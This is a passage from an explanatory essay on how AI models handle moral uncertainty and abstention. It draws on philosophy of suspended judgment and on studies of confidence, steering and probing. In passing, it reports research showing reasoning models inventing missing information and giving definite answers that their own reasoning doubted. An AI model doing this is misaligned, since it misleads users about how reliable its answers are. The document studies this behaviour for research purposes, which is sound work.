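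Most of Llama's fall in the table came from putting any unrelated text before the question, since neutral anecdotes alone lowered its score to 75.7%. For Qwen the content mattered, because neutral anecdotes slightly raised its score. Unpleasant anecdotes also made Qwen's judgments of other people harsher. On 500 questions from the Norm Bank, the collection used to train Delphi, they raised its average probability for "It's wrong" from 11.9% to 33.1%.

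Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Letting them reason first reduced the effect in clear scenarios but did not remove it. GPT-4.1's verdicts barely changed on MoralChoice, and the three models whose verdicts changed more, or could have, are small, so these results are more of a concern for small classifiers than for leading models.

### What low entropy can mean

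Low entropy means only that a model keeps giving the same answer. The facts of the case may support that answer, the model may have a stable bias, or a particular way of asking may trigger the same reply each time. Changing the question can help distinguish these causes. In the invented example below, three models judge a comforting lie about a friend's singing. The developer first rewords the question, then adds that the friend will spend her savings on a recording because of the lie.

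| Explanation of the low entropy | "Acceptable", original question | "Acceptable", reworded | "Acceptable", savings at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-supported verdict | 98% | 97% | 15% |
| Stable bias | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Habit of phrasing | 98% | 30% | 98% |

All three models have an entropy of 0.14 on the original question, and all three would answer it at any ordinary threshold.

GPT-4.1's answers to the clear MoralChoice scenarios seem at least partly well supported by this standard, because they match the annotators' preferences and stay stable when irrelevant anecdotes are added. A complete test would also change the morally important facts and check whether the answers change accordingly.

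Stable bias is easiest to see when models that each answer consistently contradict one another. *ABHBench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) asked models to imagine being an android that can obtain information vital to human safety by killing another android. In 118 trials each, GPT-4.1 mini always chose to kill and GPT-4o mini never did. Both have an entropy of zero, but because they disagree, at least one must be certain for some reason other than the strength of the case. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), a Claude model chose full disclosure in a financial scenario however much data someone requested, while 85% to 90% of the time Kimi K2.6 followed its operator's instruction to hold back. According to the same study, a firm preference in ambiguous cases can persist when added facts make the case clear and should override it.

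Disagreement with the public is weaker evidence of bias, since one person can reasonably be certain about a question that divides everyone else. It is more worrying when many models share that certainty. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compared 23 leading models with people on ten scenarios. Where most models sided with the human majority, 52% to 74% of people held the majority view, compared with 87% to 99% of the models' answers. On three scenarios, most of the models' answers opposed the human majority. Someone who relied on the models' agreement would conclude that these questions were nearly settled.

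A verdict that ignores an added fact is not necessarily biased either. Someone who thinks all lies are wrong will condemn the lie about the singing on principle, whether or not savings are at stake. The test shows which facts change a verdict, but someone still has to judge whether they should.

A model can give nearly the same verdicts every time it is asked and still change many of them when the prompt is presented differently. GPT-4.1 was the most self-consistent model in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, with 3.9% disagreement between runs. Yet 39% of its verdicts changed when the researchers moved essentially the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers normally put standing instructions. Across all four models, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the prompt asked for an explanation first. In *ABHBench*, 9 of 12 models behaved significantly differently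 when a dilemma appeared as scenes from a video game instead of a short text.

### How often researchers measure uncertainty

Most evaluations of moral judgment would not detect any of this. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. Fifty-two of them (75%) compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, usually without checking whether the model would give the same judgment again.

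The survey's closest category to uncertainty is consistency across similar scenarios or repeated questions, which 28 papers (41%) assessed. This is only a rough guide to how many measured confidence, because a paper can compare verdicts on two similar stories without computing a probability for either, or read a model's probabilities without repeating any questions. Three papers (4%) tested whether a model could identify when it needed more information before judging, and Snoswell and colleagues name ClarifyDelphi as the clearest example.

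## Abstention learned in training and whether it counts as suspended judgment

A developer can apply a threshold on entropy or confidence to a model's answers after training, or train the model to output "abstain" as well as "wrong" and "acceptable". Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, argues that a system that learns to abstain can do something like suspending judgment, while a system with a threshold attached cannot.

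### Two ways to train abstention

The more direct method is to label some training examples "abstain", so that the model learns "abstain" as it learns any other class. The loss, which is the penalty that training is meant to reduce, is 0 when the output matches the label and 1 when it doesn't. For example, the loss is 1 if the model outputs "wrong" for a case labelled "abstain" or "abstain" for a case labelled "wrong".

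Suppose the training data contain ten comforting lies so similar that the model has to treat them alike. Four are labelled "wrong", three "acceptable" and three "abstain". Answering "wrong" matches four labels, and either other answer matches only three, so the model learns to answer "wrong". A model trained on such labels learns to abstain where "abstain" is the most likely label, and it may be very unsure in cases where it doesn't abstain.

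Schuster sees two drawbacks in this method. Labelling takes a lot of work, and people often can't predict which examples will be hard for the machine, since many of those are easy for a person.

The second method leaves the labels as they are and changes the loss. If y is the label and f(x) is the output for input x, the loss is

- 0 if f(x) = y,
- α if f(x) = abstain,
- 1 otherwise.

α is the penalty for abstaining, written c in Chow's rule. With α = 0.2, the totals for ten similar lies are as follows.

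| Labels | Loss if the model says "wrong" | Loss if it says "acceptable" | Loss if it abstains | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 "wrong", 3 "acceptable" | 3 | 7 | 2 | abstain |
| 9 "wrong", 1 "acceptable" | 1 | 9 | 2 | wrong |
| 2 "wrong", 8 "acceptable" | 8 | 2 | 2 | tie |

None of these examples has the label "abstain", but the model still learns to abstain where the labels conflict enough. (The losses that engineers use are more complicated, because a network learns poorly from a penalty that jumps between three values.)

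Schuster describes an experiment by Thulasidasan and colleagues that shows how specific this learning can be. They scrambled the labels on a tenth of their training images and added a smudge to each of those images. The network learned to associate the smudge with abstaining, and a heat map of the image regions that led it to abstain highlighted the smudge. When they instead scrambled the labels on all the monkey pictures, the heat map highlighted typical monkey features.

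The α loss trains a model to abstain only where its training labels conflict. Like a model that uses a threshold, it may therefore fail to abstain on unfamiliar cases, such as switching off a dead friend's digital copy.

### A trained "TBD" class

*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes EvaluatorDPT, a working example of labelled abstention. The model outputs YES, NO or TBD (to be determined) and is meant for software that must approve an action, block it or refer it to a person.

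EvaluatorDPT is built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and trained on about 419,000 examples. Most come from two public collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, in which annotators compared pairs of sentences. The label is YES if the first sentence supports the second, NO if it contradicts the second, and TBD if it does neither. For example, "The manager approved one new project this quarter" does not establish that the manager approved all of them.

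On 44,597 test examples, the model gave the right output 82.6% of the time.

| Correct label | Output YES | Output NO | Output TBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 12,539 | 994 | 1,350 |
| NO | 1,014 | 13,108 | 1,528 |
| TBD | 1,729 | 1,143 | 11,192 |

TBD was the hardest class. The model gave a definite answer on 20% of the examples where it should have deferred, and 20% of its deferrals were on examples that had a definite answer. When it wrongly answered YES on TBD examples, its average confidence was 0.74. In one example, the first sentence called a man named Bauerstein clever and the second called him old. The model answered NO with a probability of 0.715, although the first sentence does not mention his age.

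Chandrasekaran compares the model with a version that has to answer YES or NO. The average F1 score across the three classes, which combines missed cases and false alarms, falls from 0.825 to 0.495. Much of this drop is automatic, because a model that cannot output TBD always scores zero on that class. Chandrasekaran did not train a separate two-class model with a threshold, so the comparison does not show whether learning to abstain works better than thresholding.

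The operator can also apply a threshold to the trained model, so that any output with a probability below it becomes TBD. TBD can then arise in two ways, as these invented cases with a threshold of 0.6 show.

| Probability of YES | Probability of NO | Probability of TBD | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | TBD, because nothing reaches 0.6 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 | TBD, as the learned class |

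In the first case, the model gives a 95% probability that the text settles the matter but can't determine which way. In the second, it gives a 90% probability that the text leaves the matter open. Both cases produce the output "TBD", but the system is designed to log the probabilities, so an auditor could use them to tell the cases apart.

YES means that a text supports a statement, not that an action is right, so none of these decisions is a moral one. The paper cites ETHICS and other collections of moral judgments only as background for extra outputs about values and emotions, and it reports no results for those outputs. If the model were given "Jon told his friend a comforting lie" and "Jon did something wrong", TBD might well be correct under the labelling rule, because the first sentence neither states nor contradicts the second. That output would mean that the sentence doesn't settle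 whether Jon did something wrong, not that the ethics of lying is unsettled.

### What suspending judgment involves

Philosophers who study suspended judgment mostly agree that it takes more than having no belief either way. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, points out that cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgment about it. Having also considered the question is still not enough. In one of her examples, a man starts to wonder whether Friedman's mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in 1970, but then his plumber arrives and he forgets about it. He has considered the question and has no belief about the answer, but has not suspended judgment.

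Resisting belief is not enough for suspending judgment either. Someone who is terrified of spiders may refuse to form any belief about how well spiders see, just to avoid thinking about them. Friedman concludes that suspending judgment requires an attitude of indecision towards the question. She adds that a person can favour one answer and still suspend judgment, and that someone who thinks a question has no true answer is not agnostic about it.

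In *Suspending is Believing*, Raleigh imagines a simple creature that forms a belief when its evidence is strong and otherwise does nothing. Doing nothing is a reasonable response to weak evidence, but the creature has no neutral opinion. Raleigh identifies the missing attitude as the belief that one cannot yet tell, on one's evidence, whether the claim is true.

Raleigh also denies that suspending judgment is the same as having middling confidence. The holder of a lottery ticket can suspend judgment on whether it will win, although the chance is tiny. A person can also suspend judgment on each of ten independent claims with even odds, and on whether at least one of them is true, although the probability of that is 99.9%. On one rival view, belief is a probability of 1, disbelief is a probability of 0, and suspension is any precise probability in between. *Absence of evidence against belief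 as credence 1* (2022) answers one of Friedman's objections to that view, arguing that she fails to distinguish two kinds of missing evidence.

For Wagner (2024), in *Committing to Indecision*, being undecided is only the starting point, and suspending judgment means committing to indecision. She describes three ways of doing this:

- A physicist concludes after decades of work that science will never establish what happened before the Big Bang. She accepts indecision as the result of her inquiry.
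- A juror leans towards "guilty" after the first of four witnesses, but resolves to stay undecided until she has heard the others.
- A lay judge hears an illegally obtained recording. He still believes what it reveals, but sets that belief aside when he considers the verdict.

Ferrari and Incurvati, whose work Schuster draws on, distinguish two reasons for suspending judgment. In epistemic suspension, a person thinks the question could be answered in principle, but not from their current position. In indeterminacy suspension, the person thinks the question has no determinate answer, as some mathematicians think of the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. They also hold that refraining from belief involves a commitment to staying uncommitted.

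In *Suspended Judgement Rebooted*, Guilielmo thinks that requiring a commitment makes suspension too elaborate. A pedestrian who sees a car coming and can't tell whether it will stop has suspended judgment, but has hardly taken a stand on their own neutrality. On his account, a person suspends judgment when considering a question leaves them unable to judge it.

### Schuster's argument

Belief, disbelief and suspended judgment are three responses to the same question. Schuster argues that abstention in a threshold system responds to a different question. When asked whether the comforting lie is wrong, the system first outputs "wrong", exactly as it would without a threshold. Another part of the program then checks whether that output is certain enough, and the abstention responds to this second question. Because the system has already answered the first question, it has not suspended judgment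 on it.

She extends the argument to systems that screen out unfamiliar inputs before the classifier runs. When such a system abstains, there is no verdict to withhold, but the abstention still concerns a different question, whether the classifier should handle the input.

When a system learns to abstain in training, "abstain" competes with "wrong" and "acceptable" as a response to the original question. Schuster therefore thinks learned abstention can count as a form of suspension. She compares labelled training to indeterminacy suspension, because the developers have in effect told the model that certain cases have no ordinary answer. She concedes that "abstain" then becomes one more defined answer. Ferrari and Incurvati acknowledge a similar problem, which is that choosing "indeterminate" arguably no longer counts as suspending once it is on the list of answers.

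She thinks training with the α loss is more like epistemic suspension. The model learns to opt out when answering would incur too high a loss. It never learns that a case lacks an answer, because every training example has an ordinary label. She compares this to the view, held by many philosophers, that suspension is more sophisticated than belief because it involves assessing whether one is in a position to answer.

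This pairing of training methods with kinds of suspension is doubtful. EvaluatorDPT learned TBD from labels, but those labels mean that the text does not settle the matter, which is a judgment about evidence, not indeterminacy. Conversely, a model trained with the α loss may abstain on the comforting lie because people who know all the facts still disagree about white lies, and more labels would not resolve that disagreement. The kind of suspension that a learned abstention resembles depends on what the labels mean and why they conflict, and the training method does not determine either.

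### The same abstentions from both systems

The larger claim, that learned systems can suspend judgment in a way threshold systems cannot, faces a mathematical difficulty, because ideal versions of the two abstain on the same inputs, apart from ties, and give the same verdicts on all the others. The α loss uses the same penalties as Chow's rule, so the best possible model trained on it follows that rule and abstains when the most likely verdict has a probability below 1 − α. A threshold system with accurate probabilities and a cut-off of 1 − α does the same.

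In practice, a model trained to abstain will differ somewhat from one that abstains by applying a threshold to its estimated probabilities. With two verdicts and α = 0.2, the first model only has to learn where the probability of "wrong" crosses 0.2 and 0.8, and it may do this better than a model that has to estimate the probability everywhere. The threshold is easier to adjust, because the model trained to abstain has to be retrained whenever α changes. But even if training places the boundary more accurately, a verdict hidden by abstention would still not be suspended judgment.

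The equivalence does not hold for models trained on "abstain" labels, because those labels add information that the other labels lack. If annotators mark euthanasia cases "abstain" on principle, the model will abstain on them even if nearly everyone willing to give a verdict would give the same one.

For the α loss, then, any difference must lie in how the system arrives at its abstentions. Friedman's juror example suggests that this could be enough. A reader who concludes that he has no idea about her mother and a reader who forgets the question both end up without a belief, but only the first has suspended judgment. Identical outputs therefore don't refute Schuster.

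They do mean that her case depends on what happens inside the systems, and the order of the two questions is a weak basis for it. A programmer could rewrite the threshold system to check first whether the probability of "wrong" is between 0.2 and 0.8. If it is, the program abstains; otherwise, it looks up which verdict leads. The rewritten program never selects a verdict on the comforting lie, although its classifier and all its outputs are unchanged. It would be strange if swapping two steps turned a hidden verdict into suspended judgment.

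A network trained with the α loss could also work like a threshold system, since nothing in the training method rules this out. Its early layers might estimate the probability of "wrong", and its last layer might compare that estimate with 0.2 and 0.8.

### Whether 0.55 is already an answer

People can favour an answer without having settled on it, as Friedman says of agnostics. The same could be said of the rewritten program if a defender of Schuster replies that it still contains a probability, and that a probability of 0.55 for "wrong" favours "wrong". Schuster herself remarks that a threshold system's answer includes the probabilities as well as the chosen class. If so, the system's answer at 0.55 is that the two verdicts are almost equally likely, which does not settle whether the lie is wrong.

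Abstention is harder to count as suspended judgment when the probability is high. If a system assigns 0.97 to its verdict on theft but abstains because its threshold is 0.99, the abstention looks more like caution about stating an opinion, since a person that confident would normally have one. The closest of Wagner's cases is the lay judge who keeps his belief but does not use it. The comparison is imperfect because the judge sets his belief aside to inquire into something else, whereas the system stops there.

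No particular probability marks the point where a leaning becomes an answer. The lottery example shows that a person can be almost certain of something and still suspend judgment. If suspending judgment meant assigning any precise probability strictly between 0 and 1, the system would be suspending judgment at both 0.55 and 0.97, and on nearly every input it answers. This view would therefore not help explain what distinguishes the inputs on which it abstains.

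A probability of 0.55 is not enough for suspended judgment either, if Raleigh is right that suspending requires a view about whether one can tell. But his account gives some support to counting a threshold system's abstention as suspended judgment. The system's second step checks whether its confidence is high enough to answer, and Raleigh thinks a person who suspends judgment settles roughly the same question. Schuster objected that to abstain is to answer this second question, but on Raleigh's theory the same is true of suspending judgment.

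Schuster anticipates this and gives two replies. The first is that suspension requires indecision, and a threshold system has already selected an answer. But the rewritten program selects none, and she acknowledges that on Raleigh's account a person is undecided because of a belief about their evidence. Her second reply is that the part that checks the confidence is separate from the part that predicts, so it is hard to describe it as assessing its own evidence. But if the two parts count as one system, that system does assess its own confidence. It does so only by comparing a number with a cut-off that a developer chose, which is far less than believing that one cannot tell.

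### A better argument for learned abstention

Schuster's conclusion is better supported by what each system has learned about the inputs on which it abstains. Without its threshold, a threshold system is a complete classifier that developers trained to answer every question. A system trained with the α loss may have no comparable answer for the inputs on which it abstains, because once it abstains on an input, training has little effect on which verdict it ranks second.

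Suppose the network assigns its three outputs weights that sum to 1, and the loss is the weighted average of their losses. For the comforting lie, the expected loss is 0.3 for "wrong", 0.7 for "acceptable" and 0.2 for abstaining.

| Weight on "wrong" | Weight on "acceptable" | Weight on "abstain" | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.206 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.202 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.210 |

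Putting all the remaining weight on the likelier verdict instead of the less likely one lowers the loss by only 0.008, so training does little to rank the two. If a user forbade the network to abstain, its answer might depend on chance features of training, such as its random starting values. An answer that did would not count as a hidden verdict, because the network would not give it reliably.

This argument does not depend on the order of steps in a program, and it identifies a difference that can exist even when two systems abstain on the same inputs. But it guarantees nothing about any particular network. A network may learn to favour "wrong" early in training, before it learns to abstain on the lie, and may keep that preference. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given network has done so.

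The argument also does not establish that the system suspends judgment. It shows at most that there may be no verdict behind the abstention, and Friedman's cavemen had no verdict either, yet did not suspend judgment. The system would still need an attitude of indecision on her account, a belief that it cannot tell on Raleigh's, or a commitment on Wagner's. It comes closest to Guilielmo's condition, since it processes the question and, as a result, produces no verdict. But he is describing minds that consider questions, and whether a classifier considers anything is as unclear as whether it believes anything.

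### Who decides that a moral case deserves "abstain"

In a medical dataset, developers might label an image "abstain" because it is blurred. In a moral dataset, they have no such neutral test for deciding whether a case about a comforting lie should get that label, so its meaning depends on the instructions they give annotators.

| Instruction: choose "abstain" if | What the label says about the lie | Is it a moral verdict? |
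|---|---|---|
| the description lacks a decisive fact | more facts could settle the case | partly, since the annotator has to judge which facts matter |
| you can't make up your mind | this annotator is undecided | no |
| people disagree about it | opinion is divided | no |
| reasonable people can disagree about it | neither side is being unreasonable | yes |
| there is no right answer | neither verdict is correct | it is a claim about ethics itself |

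A model trained on any of these labels would output the same word, "abstain". Only the second instruction asks annotators to report their own indecision, and even then the model learns only to predict when people are undecided. Annotators who follow the last instruction are not suspending judgment by Friedman's standard, because they have concluded that the question has no true answer.

Developers could calculate the "abstain" label from votes instead of asking annotators for it. If they applied it whenever fewer than 80% of voters agreed, the comforting lie, which 70% condemn, would be labeled "abstain". But if 30% of voters thought that wives should obey their husbands, that question would be labeled "abstain" too, and users could easily take this to mean that both answers are respectable. Lowering the cut-off to 65% would give both cases firm verdicts. Developers therefore decide which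 moral questions the system treats as open when they choose the cut-off and whom to poll.

With the α loss, someone has to set α but doesn't have to pick out particular cases. Schuster notes that the penalty for abstaining can depend on the correct label. In cancer detection, for example, it might make sense to penalize abstaining on benign tumours more than on malignant ones. A developer of a moral classifier might decide that failing to condemn a wrong action is worse than failing to approve an innocent one, and set the penalty for abstaining at 0.4 for actions labelled "wrong" and 0.1 for those labelled "acceptable".

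For the comforting lie, with a 0.7 probability of "wrong", abstaining then has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31. Answering "wrong" has an expected loss of 0.30, so the system answers "wrong". For the lie to the dying man, with a 0.3 probability of "wrong", abstaining has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19, compared with 0.30 for answering "acceptable", so the system abstains. If abstaining always had a loss of 0.2, the system would have abstained on both lies. The developer's moral view about when abstaining is worse has therefore changed one output without any change to the training labels.

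## Testing whether a verdict lies behind an abstention

When a network abstains on a case, it may have computed a verdict without outputting it, or it may have no verdict. Its training method does not establish which is true. Experiments can give better evidence, because the two possibilities predict different results when researchers force an answer, reword the question, examine the network's internal activity or lower the confidence threshold for answering.

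### What each reading predicts

Suppose a model abstains on the comforting lie.

| Test | If there is a hidden verdict | If the model withholds judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid abstaining and ask ten times | the same verdict nearly every time | a mixture of verdicts |
| Reword the question or reorder the options | the verdict stays the same | the verdict often changes |
| Examine internal activity while the model abstains | a signal that matches the forced verdict | no such signal |
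| Lower the threshold for answering | the forced verdict appears | no particular verdict appears |

Some results are consistent with either a hidden verdict or no verdict at all. If the forced answers split seven to three, the majority answer could be a weakly held verdict, or it could be the kind of leaning that undecided people also have. Lowering the confidence threshold always produces some answers from a system that computes probabilities, so that test is informative only if those answers match the ones from another test.

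Even ten identical answers don't show that the model had a verdict when it abstained, because it may have reached one only when it was required to answer, as some people in the kidney survey may have done.

### GPT-4o with and without the option to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to running all these tests, but it used factual questions. It tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on 1,000 questions with four possible answers each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

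In the first phase, GPT-4o had to pick an answer, and it was right 63.7% of the time. Its confidence was the probability it gave to the option it chose, rescaled using a separate set of 1,000 questions. The expected calibration error was 0.046, so confidence and accuracy differed by about five percentage points on average. The AUROC was 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time.

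In the second phase, GPT-4o saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. It abstained on 56.6% of them, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its confidence in the first phase predicted these abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how much relevant text Wikipedia had. According to the researchers' fitted curve, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, which they call its implicit threshold. (The coefficients they list for a model using confidence alone put that point at 56%, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

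Confidence was the best predictor the researchers tested, but GPT-4o's abstentions followed it only loosely. By their figures, GPT-4o would abstain 73% of the time at 57% confidence and 27% of the time at 97% confidence. Accuracy on the answered questions rose only to 69.1%. If the AUROC of 0.90 held for these questions and the confidences followed bell curves, answering only the 43.4% with the highest confidence would have given about 94% accuracy.

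A model that abstains still gives some probability to each of the four real answers, so the researchers could check whether its earlier answer was still the most probable of the four. GPT-4o's earlier answer was still the most probable in 82.0% of all second-phase trials. The figures for the other three models show how much this result depends on whether the model abstained.

| Model | Earlier answer still ahead, model answered | Earlier answer still ahead, model abstained |
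|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 66.9% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 91.7% | 67.4% |
| Qwen 80B | 90.4% | 76.7% |

Random guessing would give 25%, so most of these abstentions hid at least a leaning toward one answer. But the leading answer changed in a quarter to a third of them, too often for every abstention to hide a reliable verdict. As with the coin flips, an average of 67% could come from firm answers to some questions and no firm answers to others.

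### Changing confidence and changing the threshold

The third phase tested causation with activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. This requires access to the model's internals, so Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. To find the pattern, they took 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with a wide margin over abstaining, and 25 that it had answered correctly with a narrow margin. They subtracted the average activity on the narrow-margin questions from the average on the wide-margin questions.

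Adding this pattern made Gemma abstain less, and subtracting it made Gemma abstain more. On 500 new questions, the abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%, compared with about 28% without steering. Gemma was right on 59.2% of the questions it answered at the highest abstention rate and 53.7% at the lowest. If the answers it gave at the highest rate stayed the same at the lowest, the additional answers were right about half the time, twice as often as guesses would be. Gemma therefore had useful information about many of the questions on which it had abstained.

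The researchers attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining towards the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how Gemma used its confidence. The 67.1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gemma always gave its most probable output and so abstained exactly when "abstain" was more probable than every real answer. A measure of how the gap between these probabilities changed is bound to predict abstention well. The steering pattern came from the same gap, so it may represent readiness to answer more than confidence that an answer is right.

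In the fourth phase, the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. This gave 11,000 trials. If C is its first-phase confidence in percent, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

T = 1.80 × C − 97.6.

At a confidence of 80%, T is about 46%. A model following the instruction exactly would abstain only once the threshold passed 80%, so GPT-4o was far more cautious than the instruction required. It answered more often when the threshold was lowered, as the hidden-verdict reading predicts. The first-phase answer was still ahead of the other real options in 81.6% of trials.

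The researchers also showed each model its first-phase answer and asked it to rate that answer on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but adding them improved the prediction of abstention in all four models. Abstaining therefore seems to depend on more than the strength of the leading answer. It also fits poorly into Schuster's division between threshold systems and learned abstention, because "abstain" is a fifth option alongside the four answers, yet the models behave as if they compare a confidence with a threshold.

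The calibration figures don't carry over to moral questions, because they depend on each question having a known correct answer. The link between confidence and abstention might still hold, but it would need to be measured again with moral cases. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and told the model to abstain if it saw no clearly correct one. That instruction would mean something different in a moral case, so a model asked about a comforting lie might abstain for reasons other than being undecided. The models also answered with a single number without reasoning first, and reasoning might change both their verdicts and their confidence.

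### Forced answers made on the spot

A model that is forced to answer can do so consistently even when the given information doesn't settle the question. Hosseini and colleagues asked models such questions in their August 2026 study of preference queries. For example, if someone ranks tea first and has coffee and juice tied for second, the ranking doesn't determine whether coffee is among their top two drinks, because only one of the tied drinks can take second place.

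In one version of this task, models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". In another, they first listed the top items and then had to answer "yes" or "no".

| Model | "Uncertain", when available | "Yes", when forced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| OSS-120B | 30% | 90% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 90% |

GPT-5.2 said "uncertain" most of the time when that option was available, but nearly always said "yes" without it. The forced answers more likely reflect a convention it adopted because the question required one, counting everything in a tie as included, than a view it had held all along. Asking for the list first probably encouraged this, since a model that has just listed both tied drinks will naturally say that coffee is among them.

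The models' tendency to compare two bundles by their best items is equally stable. On 60 comparisons that the ranking did not settle, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and OSS-120B never abstained, even at a temperature of 0. At most 17% of any model's answers mentioned that this rule was an assumption. When the researchers let models write programs to answer such questions, the code they wrote included the same assumption.

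Offering models an explicit way to report uncertainty removed the problem only in some settings. In one task, models read a list of statements such as "a is preferred to b" and had to say which of two items the person preferred. When the statements didn't connect the two items, Claude 4.5 Sonnet almost never pointed this out unprompted, but it nearly always did so when "not enough information to decide" was among the options. Adding that option also reduced its accuracy from 100% to 33% on a set of questions that the statements did answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro never chose "uncertain" in the question about ties.

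So far, the term "hidden verdict" has covered both a verdict the system has already computed and one it would reliably give if forced. These results separate the two. A fixed rule for breaking ties produces the second without the first. If a moral classifier had the rule "when in doubt, condemn", it would answer "wrong" every time it was forced to judge the comforting lie, whatever the wording, even though it had reached no verdict before it was forced to answer.

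Asking about the opposite action can expose such a rule. A model that has judged a comforting lie wrong should judge it acceptable not to tell the lie. If the model abstains on both actions when allowed to and condemns both when forced to answer, the forced answers probably come from a default. A dilemma in which every choice is wrong would produce the same pattern, but comforting lies are seldom such dilemmas.

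### Reasoning models that answer anyway

Training a model to reason at length can make it abstain less. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. They measured abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. Two comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning training because each pairs a model with a further-trained version of itself.

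| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, trained from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, trained from it | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, while accuracy rose slightly. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Their written reasoning also expressed more uncertainty than their final answers. *AbstentionBench* suggests that rewarding correct answers in training makes models give definite ones.

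A later paper, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), found that reasoning models can internally register that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. This is the reverse of a hidden verdict, since the model gives an answer without reporting that the problem has no solution. The models in *AbstentionBench* are now old, but GPT-5.2 and the other models that Hosseini and colleagues tested also answered many questions they should have left open.

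The benchmark includes the dilemmas from MoralChoice and counts abstention as the right response to all the ambiguous ones. It counts a definite verdict on these as a failure, though a thoughtful person might well have one. It counts a reply that sets out several perspectives as abstention, whether or not the model favours one of them. The recall figures therefore can't show whether a model that abstained on a dilemma had a verdict.

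### Looking for moral verdicts inside models

No published experiment appears to have looked for a moral verdict inside a model while it abstains. Researchers who collect abstentions on moral questions often exclude them from analysis. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when choosing between values. When stating their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The analysis dropped those answers because it required rankings.

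*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) likewise excluded the 4.30% of trials that it flagged as refusals. In most of its refusals, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite discussed the dilemma but declined to rate it on a numerical scale. These would be good cases for the missing experiment, because the model had considered the question in writing.

Studies of models that do give verdicts suggest what a search might find. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) gave 14 open models phrases to complete, such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". In each model, they identified ten attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words) that strongly affected whether the model preferred a word like "justified" or one like "wrong". When they removed these heads' output while the models processed 400 scenarios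 from ETHICS, the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable scenarios shrank by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

The models also relied on these heads when the prompt included no request for a judgment, so a model might evaluate an action internally even when it abstains. But the same heads were just as important for judging whether something was rude or unwise. They also responded to phrases that described something good or bad happening to a person, without any conduct to judge. Their activity during an abstention might therefore reflect only that something bad happens in the story.

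*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) concludes that small models represent the tension between moral concerns, "not a pre-resolved judgment", which is closer to withheld judgment. The study used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. For each pair of moral concerns, such as care and authority, a probe learned to distinguish dilemmas between the two from matched neutral sentences. One dilemma was about a nurse who gave a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would have meant hours more agony. The probes were 94.2% accurate, and most of what they detected was specific to the conflict rather than a mixture of the two concerns. But the probes never had to separate right from wrong, so they could not have detected a verdict if there was one.

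Steering can also change moral verdicts. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) found an internal direction that separates questions about rules from questions about consequences. Pushing a model along this direction changed its verdicts about as much as rewriting the question did, and about 2.3 times as much as pushing it in a random direction. But random directions may be too easy a comparison. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compared vectors for Kantian ethics and utilitarianism on moral dilemmas and found that each could replace the other. A steering vector may therefore change a verdict without representing the concept it is named after.

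### An experiment that would fill the gap

An experiment on moral abstention could combine Kumaran and colleagues' phases with a probe for verdicts. It would need an open model and several thousand moral stories, some clear and some that people disagree about.

1. Ask for a verdict on every story without allowing abstention. Use several wordings, and swap which letter stands for "wrong" so that the probe can't simply learn the letter.
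2. Ask again, this time with separate options for "I can't decide", "it depends on a missing fact" and "there is no right answer".
3. Train a probe to predict the forced verdict from the model's internal activity in the second step, using only stories on which it gave a verdict there.
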